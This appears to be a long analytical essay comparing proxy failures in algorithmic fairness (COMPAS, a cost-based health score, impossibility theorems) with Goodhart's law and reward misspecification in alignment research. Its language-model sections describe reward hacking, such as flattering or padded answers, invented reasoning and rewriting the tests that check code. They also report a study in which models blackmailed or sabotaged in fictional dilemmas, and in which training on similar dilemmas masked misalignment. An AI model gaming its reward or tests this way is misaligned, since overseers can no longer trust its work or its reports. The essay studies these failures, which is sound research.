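When both error rates were 20 percent, the model that used the label uncorrected did slightly better than the one with the exact correction, at 75 percent against 73. Equal error rates do not move the point at which a case's probability passes 50 percent, so there was less to correct. The basic method also assumes the same error rates for everyone who received the same decision. Label bias violates this assumption, so a developer would need separate error rates for each group.

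### Fairness as a contested construct

Jacobs and Wallach ask the same questions about fairness. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so it is a construct, and criteria such as predictive parity and error-rate balance are operationalizations of it. They call it an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Predictive parity reflects the view that a flag should mean the same thing whatever a defendant's race, while error-rate balance reflects the view that the burden of mistakes should be comparable across races. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values, and that arguing in formulas hid the choice between these values from the people it would affect most.

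If two fairness metrics measure different things, the impossibility theorem is less of a paradox, because there is no reason to expect them to agree. The theorem shows when they cannot, and people must then decide which of those things matters more.

This fits the COMPAS dispute well, since the two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers, but it fits some other disputes less well. Goel and colleagues object to equal error rates in diabetes screening because these rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, which is a complaint about discriminant validity. Someone who wants equal treatment for people at equal risk could reject error-rate balance as a poor measure of that without giving up any of their values.

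How an outcome is measured can also determine whether fairness criteria conflict. Suppose that 40 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 75 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 50 percent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 percent, so no imperfect score can be both calibrated and balanced for arrests. The base rates for reoffending itself are equal, so the theorem does not rule out a score that is both calibrated and balanced for reoffending. The two sides could argue about which value to give up even though the conflict came from the arrest records.

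Many people presumably want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone and also want mistakes to fall equally. It doesn't help them much to hear that the formulas express different values. They learn more from the theorem, which they could not easily have worked out in ordinary language. Jacobs and Wallach have a good case that the choice should be public, but people need the mathematics to know what they are choosing between.

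Wang and colleagues give the theorem a stronger moral reading, as a formal version of the familiar point that a system will be unjust if it considers only how people differ now and ignores why. The proof does not support this reading, because it uses the base rates but not their causes. It holds equally for a disease that is more common in one sex. Past injustice may be a good reason to care about the conflict, but the evidence for it has to come from history.

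### Where the tests stop

No test can settle whether a measure is valid, because the true value is missing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends checking a model against several outcomes, for example by training it to predict one proxy and seeing how well it predicts the others. This works poorly if all the outcomes come from the same police files. The paper also recommends a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, which involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and listing the concerns that remain. When the proxy is arrest, these include unreported crimes, unequal arrest rates and the effects of detention. Another is whether a court should detain people for what they might do, which would remain a concern even if the model predicted crime itself perfectly.

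Validity has no pass mark either, and this affects what developers do. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), asking how they choose targets. Most were flexible about validity, but several had fixed minimums for predictive performance. One would drop a project if the model could not correctly rank a random pair of cases at least 70 percent of the time. Another, testing a new method on complications of diabetes, switched the target from heart problems to kidney problems because heart problems were hard to predict. The kidney outcome was closely tied to the model's inputs, so better performance on it may have meant little. The researchers think developers treat predictive performance more strictly because a single number can express it. Doubts about validity can still stop a project. One team gave up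 on a model for coeliac disease because its data covered only patients who already looked ill to their doctors.

A test can show that a number is a poor proxy without identifying a better one. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames the bias in COMPAS on the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, but also quotes Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' view that it may be impossible to estimate true offending directly. Fogliato and colleagues suggest building tools that predict only one type of crime, as some already do for violence between partners. This would deal with differences in arrest rates between types of crime, such as robbery and assault, but not with differences between cities, such as Memphis and Nashville.

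## Goodhart's law and reward misspecification in alignment research

In June 2016, a month after ProPublica's article on COMPAS, Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from mistakes in building a machine learning system, and named fairness only as one of several other concerns. Some accidents happen because the training data are poor, or because checking the system's work often enough would cost too much. Others happen because the designer chose the wrong objective, which can do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

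Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" involve an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

### Why designers choose bad objectives

Amodei and colleagues illustrated Goodhart's law with a cleaning robot. The designer notices that a robot that cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards it for the amount of bleach it uses. The robot can then get more reward by using too much bleach or pouring it down the drain. The link between bleach and cleaning held under ordinary circumstances and broke only when the robot was rewarded for using bleach.

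"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes objectives that fail because the system can only partly observe the goal. For example, a robot whose camera is its only evidence of whether an office is clean might disable its own vision. In principle, some reward based only on what the robot does and sees would be equivalent to rewarding a clean office, but such a reward is often too hard to use because it would have to track complicated dependencies over long periods.

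Feedback loops are another cause. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, a short burst of clicks can make one advertisement permanently dominant. The designer meant clicks to measure how useful each advertisement was, but the number of clicks now depends partly on how large the system made it.

Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes, such as partially observed goals, which make the right objective hard for anyone to choose, not just for an incompetent designer. They pointed out that similar failures had turned up in very different fields. In one, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Such examples show that the problem is widespread, but not how often a careful designer would avoid it. Amodei and colleagues also accepted that designers of simple systems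 could often correct these faults before they did much harm. Later mathematical work supports their claim better, because it derives failures from assumptions unrelated to the designer's skill.

### Four mechanisms behind one law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In its model, a regulator cannot act on the goal directly and so selects whatever scores above a threshold on a measure.

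| Mechanism | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects large errors | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall players who are not very good |
| Extremal | The usual relationship does not hold at extreme values | Wind gauges read too low in winds stronger than they were built for |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the relationship | Many windmills on a windy site alter the wind there |
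| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | The British in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats the regressional mechanism as the easiest to deal with, because a coach can use statistics to estimate how well height predicts ability. The extremal mechanism is harder to anticipate because the relationship may change sharply outside the ordinary range, and data from within that range do not show the change. The causal mechanism can operate even when the regulator understands the system perfectly, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades knowing that this will not teach them anything.

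One failure can involve several mechanisms. A robot that pours bleach down the drain is exploiting an incentive, as the cobra breeders did, and it is also using far more bleach than any robot used when the designer noticed the pattern. Identifying the mechanisms still helps because their remedies differ. For example, better statistics would help the coach but would not remove the incentive to breed cobras.

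### Selecting for errors

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to work out exactly. Let V be an option's true value, E an error, and U = V + E the proxy someone uses to choose. Assume V and E are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σV² and σE².

To estimate V from U, look for a number b such that the remainder V − bU is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is σV², because E is independent of V, and the variance of U is σV² + σE². The covariance of the remainder with U is therefore

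σV² − b(σV² + σE²),

which is zero when b = σV²/(σV² + σE²). Because all these variables are jointly normal, a remainder that is uncorrelated with U is also independent of it, so its average is zero whatever the value of U. This gives

E[V | U = u] = u · σV²/(σV² + σE²).

If the true value has variance 3 and the proxy's error has variance 1, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an average true value of 3, and one with a score of 8 has an average true value of 6. The proxy overstates the first by 1 and the second by 2, so the overstatement grows as selection becomes stricter. But the option with the higher score is still better on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a slightly more general version and points out that, if this were the only mechanism, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true value.

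The result depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose that V has a standard deviation of 1 and an option scores 10. If the errors are normal with the same spread, a value of 5 and an error of 5 are about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 10. If instead the probability density of a large error x falls only as 1/x⁴, a value of 0 and an error of 10 are about 17,000 times as likely as an even split, so a very high score is mostly due to error.

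A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied selection when value and error are independent. They proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed and the values are sufficiently less so, the average value of the selected options returns to the average over all options as the selection threshold rises, so strict selection ends up no better than choosing at random. If very large errors are rare enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options instead grows without limit.

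Moderate selection can still help when errors are heavy-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law like the one above. As selection tightened, the average value of the goal first rose and then fell back. They roughly estimate that, at a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting less than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14 percent.

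These results assume that errors are unrelated to the goal, which is often unrealistic. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that selecting strictly on the proxy still raises the goal when the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. But they also constructed a case in which the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, selecting for the proxy drives the goal down to its minimum.

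A feedback loop can produce errors of this kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommender system shows, and a designer who underestimates the drift. They sampled 100,000 random versions of the recommender. Across these versions, the designer's measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the measure produced a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They did not present this as evidence about real platforms, but the simulation shows how a fixed test can miss what a system does to its users.

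### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a designer who values several attributes but gives the system an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system cannot raise every attribute forever.

Their example is a platform whose designer wants the highest total of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The amounts below are invented to fit the resource limit.

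| | Start | Later | Later still | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement, each | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy total | 2 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
| True total | 16 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped, because revenue and engagement are low and can be raised with little loss of diversity or well-being. Later, each gain takes away more value in diversity and well-being than it adds. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers the true total by about 1.9. The system still takes that step because the proxy gives no weight to diversity or well-being.

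Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a system settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, though this need not be disastrous. Their main theorem assumes that the designer always prefers more of each attribute, that each attribute uses up resources, and that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the designer's welfare below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

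The assumption about large changes typically holds when attributes have diminishing returns or rising costs. It fails if, for example, the designer values revenue and well-being equally and the system can always exchange one unit of either for one unit of the other. Moving everything into revenue would then leave the total value unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the system optimizes one fixed proxy to the end.

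Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore considered two ways a designer could intervene. If the system can hold constant the attributes that the proxy omits, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the designer can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than the designer can respond. Both remedies require a lot of knowledge, since a designer who forgot to include well-being in the proxy, for example, cannot easily tell the system to hold it constant.

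### Why optimization can help before it harms

Optimizing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy helped at first and later did harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically for agents with a finite number of situations and actions. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The policy's expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies form a shape with flat sides. Optimization moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a side, and then it has to move along that side.

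Suppose an office robot has ten hours a day to divide between mopping, tidying and standing idle. An hour of mopping is worth 2 and an hour of tidying is worth 1, but the designer mistakenly sets the reward at 1 for mopping and 2 for tidying.

| Hours mopping, tidying, idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 0, 10, 0 | 20 | 10 |

The robot raises the proxy fastest by replacing idling with tidying, which also raises the true reward. When no idle time is left, the robot has reached a side of the shape. It can then raise the proxy further only by replacing mopping with tidying, and each hour it switches raises the proxy reward by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

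Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle, which is 60 degrees here. When the angle is less than 90 degrees, optimization that starts inside the shape raises both rewards at first. A smaller angle makes a later fall less likely but does not rule it out.

They tested how often optimizing a proxy made the true reward fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. For each world, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at various distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, the result does not show how often rewards written by people would fail.

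Karwowski and colleagues also use the geometry to decide when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, their rule is to stop when the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. For 60 degrees, the limit is 87 percent of the fastest rate. In the example, the proxy rises by 2 for each hour moved from idling to tidying, but only by 1 for each hour moved from mopping to tidying. The second change raises the proxy at 50 percent of the fastest rate, so the robot would stop before the second stage, with a true reward of 12.

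This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It loses reward because it stops optimization as soon as any reward function within the angle might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The designer also has to know the angle, or an upper limit on it, without knowing the true reward.

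### Defining reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The definition requires only that such a switch be possible, whether or not any system would make it.

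"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the designer. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the designer prefers the reverse. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot never ranks two options in the opposite order to the designer, as long as it either cleans each room or leaves it alone.

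The second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, has a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic has a reward of 1 on both, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same reward.

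The theorem strongly supports Amodei and colleagues' view that bad objectives are not just individual mistakes, because even a skilled designer cannot write a useful simplification that is safe by this standard. But almost every proxy fails the standard, so it is of little help in choosing between them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their advice that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" goes further than the theorem, because a system may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

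*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving for a system that controls traffic. Reward hacking then means doing worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes it, a proxy is hackable if its best policy π\* satisfies

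J(π\*) < J(π_ref),

where J is the true reward. The robot that gives up mopping shows the difference. Its rewards are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because its true reward falls from 12 to 10 while the proxy rises. If the reference is how it started, with a true reward of 6, they are not hackable under the later one. A designer who wants to know whether the robot is worth using would find the later definition more useful. One who wants to know when to stop training it would also need to know about the fall from 12.

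### Reward hacking in language models

Developers often train language models with a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when language models are optimized too far against a proxy reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies. They then optimized language models against the proxies. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest.

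The true score, meaning the large model's, rose at first and later fell. For the method of keeping the best answer, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. Making the language model larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, barely changed how far it could go before the score peaked.

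The true score fell, so the normal-error formula cannot be the whole explanation. Heavy-tailed errors are one possibility, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two open reward models. One model gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers written by a language model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice errors are related to the quality of an answer, whereas their more optimistic theorems assume no such relationship.

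Newer models have more ways to exploit a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what the model exploits. In the simplest case, a model writes longer or more flattering answers because these tend to score well. It may also invent reasoning to go with a correct final answer, or learn which flaws an AI system that judges its work fails to notice. A model that can use tools may rewrite the tests meant to check its code. A check on the final answer does not show how the model reached it, though developers sometimes hope to avoid reward hacking by using automatic checks in place of human preferences.

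The survey attributes all of this to compressing many human values into one score and optimizing that score hard, and predicts that it will get worse as models become more capable. The explanation resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted attributes. The prediction fits less well with Gao and colleagues' finding on model size, but they compared only two sizes of much weaker models, which wrote text and had no tests to tamper with.

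*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in which the measure was a safety test. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested its model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained versions of the model on different data and recorded how often each misbehaved.

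| Added training data | Amount (tokens of text) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two versions did equally well on the test. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, whereas the version trained to give advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on similar dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its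 training.

The advice data worked only partly because they were unlike the test. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles for its behaviour. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

This is closer to teaching to the test than to reward hacking. In these experiments the model mostly learned from example answers, so it had no reward to exploit. Instead, the researchers optimized for the test by choosing training data that resembled it. A bad result before that training was a sign of a wider problem in the model, but a good result afterwards no longer showed that the problem was gone. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes misalignment harder to detect.

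## How far the two kinds of failure match

Anthropic's safety test was a useful warning until the researchers trained Claude on similar dilemmas. The health score was never an accurate measure of need, because its target, cost, already understated Black patients' needs when the developers chose it.

### What the two kinds of proxy share

Designers in both fields choose a stand-in because they can measure it. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) describes this as common in business, where goals are often hard to quantify. The designer of Amodei and colleagues' imaginary cleaning robot could likewise measure bleach use more easily than cleanliness.

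When a proxy diverges from the intended goal, good performance on the proxy hides the fault. An auditor who compared the health score with cost would have passed it, and a designer who looked only at the robot's reward would have thought the robot was cleaning very well. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) therefore proposes a separate test of validity. If a model fails this test, its developers should reconsider what they are predicting, regardless of its fairness metrics.

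In both cases, the errors are also related to something people care about. The errors in using bills to measure patients' need were correlated with race. If they had been random, some patients would still have lost places, but no group would have lost out as a whole. Similarly, the errors of a reward that covers only revenue and engagement depend on what happens to the goods it omits.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes several ways a proxy can differ from a goal. It may leave out part of what matters, as that reward does, or include everything but weight it wrongly. It may also be a different quantity that people use because they think it is correlated with the goal. Cost is a proxy of this last kind, since nobody values high hospital costs for their own sake.

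The parallel is weaker in what the system does with the proxy. A cleaning robot acts to raise its reward, so it can change the world in ways its designer did not want. The health score only predicted bills. It was trained to predict them more accurately, not to increase them, and nothing in the study suggests that patients or clinics ran up costs to win places.

Only part of the alignment theory applies to predictive scores. Neth shows that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, that attributes omitted from the proxy end at their lowest level, also covers proxies that are merely correlated with the goal. But the result requires an optimizer that can move resources from one thing to another. In a hospital, that would mean using money that could have treated some patients to raise other patients' bills. A score that ranks patients by the bills they are likely to have anyway doesn't move money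 between them.

### What happens when selection gets stricter

Ranking patients and taking the highest is still a mild form of optimization, so one can ask whether the fault grows as the hospital becomes more selective. In the earlier example, hospitals spend $2,000 per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,600 on patients in group B, and a model predicts everyone's costs exactly. With a cutoff of c dollars, patients in group A need c/2,000 conditions to get a place and patients in group B need c/1,600. The gap is

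c/1,600 − c/2,000 = c/8,000.

At $10,000 the gap is 1.25 conditions, and at $20,000 it is 2.5.

The effect on who gets a place depends on how many patients are that ill. Suppose each group has 10,240 patients and the groups are equally sick. Suppose also that the number of conditions is a continuous measure, and that the number of patients at or above any level halves with every additional 1.25 conditions.

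| | Cutoff of $10,000 | Cutoff of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions needed, group A | 5 | 10 |
| Conditions needed, group B | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Patients chosen, group A | 640 | 40 |
| Patients chosen, group B | 320 | 10 |
| Group B's share of places | 33% | 20% |
| Average conditions of those chosen | 7.22 | 12.30 |
| Average if the hospital filled the same places by need | 7.32 | 12.65 |

Selecting by need would give each group half the places. Selecting by predicted cost gives group B a third of them at the lower cutoff and a fifth at the higher one. Stricter selection therefore makes the unfairness worse, even though the model predicts cost perfectly.

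Of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, this is closest to the regressional one, in which selecting high scores also selects large errors. The extremal mechanism does not apply, because the relationship between cost and need does not change at high values. A patient in group B must have 25 percent more conditions to reach any cutoff. The causal mechanism does not apply because the hospital does not alter this relationship by choosing patients, and the adversarial one does not apply because nobody is gaming the score.

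Even so, it is an unusual case of the regressional mechanism. Like the basketball coach, the hospital could correct for the error. It would multiply predicted costs in group B by 1.25, but it would first need a record of patients' health to work out that figure, and it would have to treat patients differently by group. Most mathematical results on Goodhart's law also assume that the error is independent of the goal, whereas here the error grows with a patient's need and its direction depends on the patient's group.

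El-Mhamdi and Hoang judge a measure by its correlation with the goal among the options left after selection. In the example, the correlation is 0.99 over all patients, 0.91 among those chosen at a cutoff of $10,000 and 0.83 at $20,000. This fall looks like a typical case of Goodhart's law, but if the hospital kept raising the cutoff, the correlation would eventually climb back towards 1, because almost everyone left would come from group A. A developer who watched only the correlation would see it recover as group B disappeared from the programme.

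### Worse than what?

Whether the cost score got worse in the sense of Goodhart's law also depends on the comparison. The patients it selects are sicker on average at higher cutoffs, so stricter selection never becomes counterproductive for the hospital.

Neth distinguishes two comparisons that can be confused under the phrase "proxy failure". Ideal proxy loss is the difference in value between the best achievable result and the result of maximizing the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the difference in value between the situation before optimization and the result afterwards. Suppose a world with happiness x and beauty y has value x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each. Maximizing happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of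 each.

In the hospital example, the ideal loss is 0.10 conditions per chosen patient at the lower cutoff and 0.35 at the higher one. The actual loss is negative if the hospital used to pick patients at random, because an average patient has only 1.8 conditions. It might be positive if doctors who knew their patients well used to pick them. These averages make the cost score look like a small inefficiency because they don't measure who loses a place, and a group can lose most of its places with little change in the average.

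Neth uses the same distinction to criticize Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem. Omitted attributes often cannot fall far enough to cause the harm it predicts, and its central assumption excludes any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get. Under Neth's more modest condition, the world already contains some of an omitted good, and losing all of it would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually do harm. The condition is plausible for a system that can reshape its surroundings, but it has little bearing on a score that only sorts people.

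Some other findings in fairness research match Goodhart's law better. The pneumonia model's rule that asthma patients had a lower risk of dying was true because those patients received aggressive treatment. A hospital that trusted the rule and sent them home would have removed that treatment, which is an example of the law's causal mechanism. Teachers teaching to the test is an example of the adversarial mechanism.

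### Conflict among specifications

Critics of the health score could name the quantity that the hospital should have predicted. No such quantity would settle the dispute over COMPAS. Even if courts had a perfect record of every crime, ProPublica and Northpointe could still disagree, unless base rates were equal or predictions were perfect.

One could still describe the dispute as misspecification. Neth allows the true utility function, a formula for how good any state of the world is, to include fairness among other things. Suppose a court cares about both calibration and balanced errors, and there is a correct way to weigh one against the other. A developer who enforces only calibration has then left something out, like the designer who rewarded only revenue and engagement. Elzayn and Goldin's equation also implies a kind of resource limit, because at a given level of accuracy, removing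 miscalibration between groups shifts the whole unfairness budget onto imbalance.

But suppose the developer then writes down the complete function with exactly the right weights. The specification is now correct, and the best available score still violates at least one criterion. Because the conflict remains after the misspecification is fixed, "conflict among specifications" is the better description. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, give this description some support by tracing the criteria to different ideas of fairness. Under certain conditions, error-rate balance is equivalent to a form of envy freeness, the idea that nobody should prefer another person's position to their own. Predictive parity is equivalent to a different idea, which they call prejudice freeness.

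The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that the criteria have equal standing. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he imagines giving people coins with different chances of landing heads and assigning the people at random to two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses only the label, forecasting heads whenever that chance is above one half.

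| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads forecasts that are right | 75% | 60% |

The predictor is as accurate as possible and does not use room membership, so it seems fair to everyone. Yet it violates error-rate balance, predictive parity and demographic parity, even though the rooms have equal base rates. Of the criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration. Violating the others may be evidence of unfairness, but Hedden argues that fairness does not require satisfying them.

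If this is right, the impossibility theorem does not describe a conflict between real requirements. The parallel with alignment would also hold again, because a developer who enforced error-rate balance would be optimizing a symptom of fairness instead of fairness itself.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck and three colleagues, who argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden concedes that nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and that real groups differ in ways the example leaves out. The example shows that unequal error rates can be innocent, but not whether they are when a court detains people because of a prediction and the mistakes fall mostly on one race.

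Calibration can also conflict with another attractive principle, that a score should not use group membership. In a variation that Hedden discusses, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and everyone in room B has a 30 percent chance. A calibrated score then has to use people's rooms, which are their groups. Hedden leans towards giving up that principle. That may be the right choice, but it is still a choice between two ideas of fairness, so ranking the criteria replaces one conflict with another.

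### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

Economists have a famous result of this kind. Three voters rank three options A, B and C. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle with no overall winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can do all of the following:

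- accept any rankings that people might have
- always produce an overall ranking
- follow any preference that everyone shares
- avoid letting one person's preferences always prevail
- rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two.

*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that several notions of fairness based on how much people gain cannot all hold, and compares its results to Arrow's impossibility theorem. In both cases, conditions that look harmless separately are impossible to satisfy together, and the conflict is not due to carelessness. Arrow described his conditions as value judgements, a description that also fits calibration and balanced errors.

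The theorems differ in what they rule out. Arrow's concerns methods that must work for every possible set of preferences, but majority voting still works for many sets, such as one in which everybody agrees. Kleinberg and colleagues' result applies to every population in which base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so no court dealing with such a population can avoid it. Their theorem also does not involve combining rankings. Philosophers have treated criteria as the voters in Arrow's theorem, but Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion's ranking is fixed, unlike a voter's, which removes the reason for demanding a method that can handle any ranking.

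More information would avoid both Arrow's impossibility and the fairness one, but the two cases differ in whether that information is available. Arrow's framework gives the voting method only rankings. If voters instead grade each option on a shared scale, from excellent to terrible, society can rank the options by their median grades and meet suitably adjusted versions of all his conditions. Voters have this information, but Arrow excluded it. Knowing what each person will do would reconcile calibration with balanced errors, but that knowledge may not exist.

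Some theorems in alignment research build directly on Arrow's. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) considers systems that must act on the preferences of many people, and generalises Arrow's theorem to that setting. It traces the impossibility to cycles like the one among the three voters. These theorems resemble the fairness results more closely than anything classed under Goodhart's law does, because they too show that a designer cannot have every property that seems desirable.

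### Whose objective is misspecified?

An objective is misspecified only relative to someone whose wishes it fails to express. Economists and alignment researchers call that person the principal. Cost was the wrong target for managers who wanted to reach the sickest patients, though it would suit an insurer looking for its most expensive customers.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), an AI system is usually defined as aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and with several people if it does the same for their combined preferences. A developer who uses the first definition can treat the insurer's goal as given and ask only whether the system achieves it. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call this direct alignment and contrast it with social alignment, which also covers a system's effects on everyone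 else. They expect direct alignment to depend mostly on better engineering, whereas social alignment involves conflicts of interest and so depends on laws and norms. By their definitions, a score that served the insurer but harmed sick patients would be directly aligned and socially misaligned.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) model the same division in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. A policymaker wants to maximize social welfare, while the algorithm's designer has a private objective. Their model describes the insurer better than one in which the designer tries to express a goal and fails.

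Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that many fairness criteria are defined from the decision-maker's side of this divide. In one example, a company promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. Two Black employees miss promotion because the algorithm predicts they are more likely to have children or to care for older relatives. An economist finds no bias, since the algorithm is maximizing profits as the company intended.

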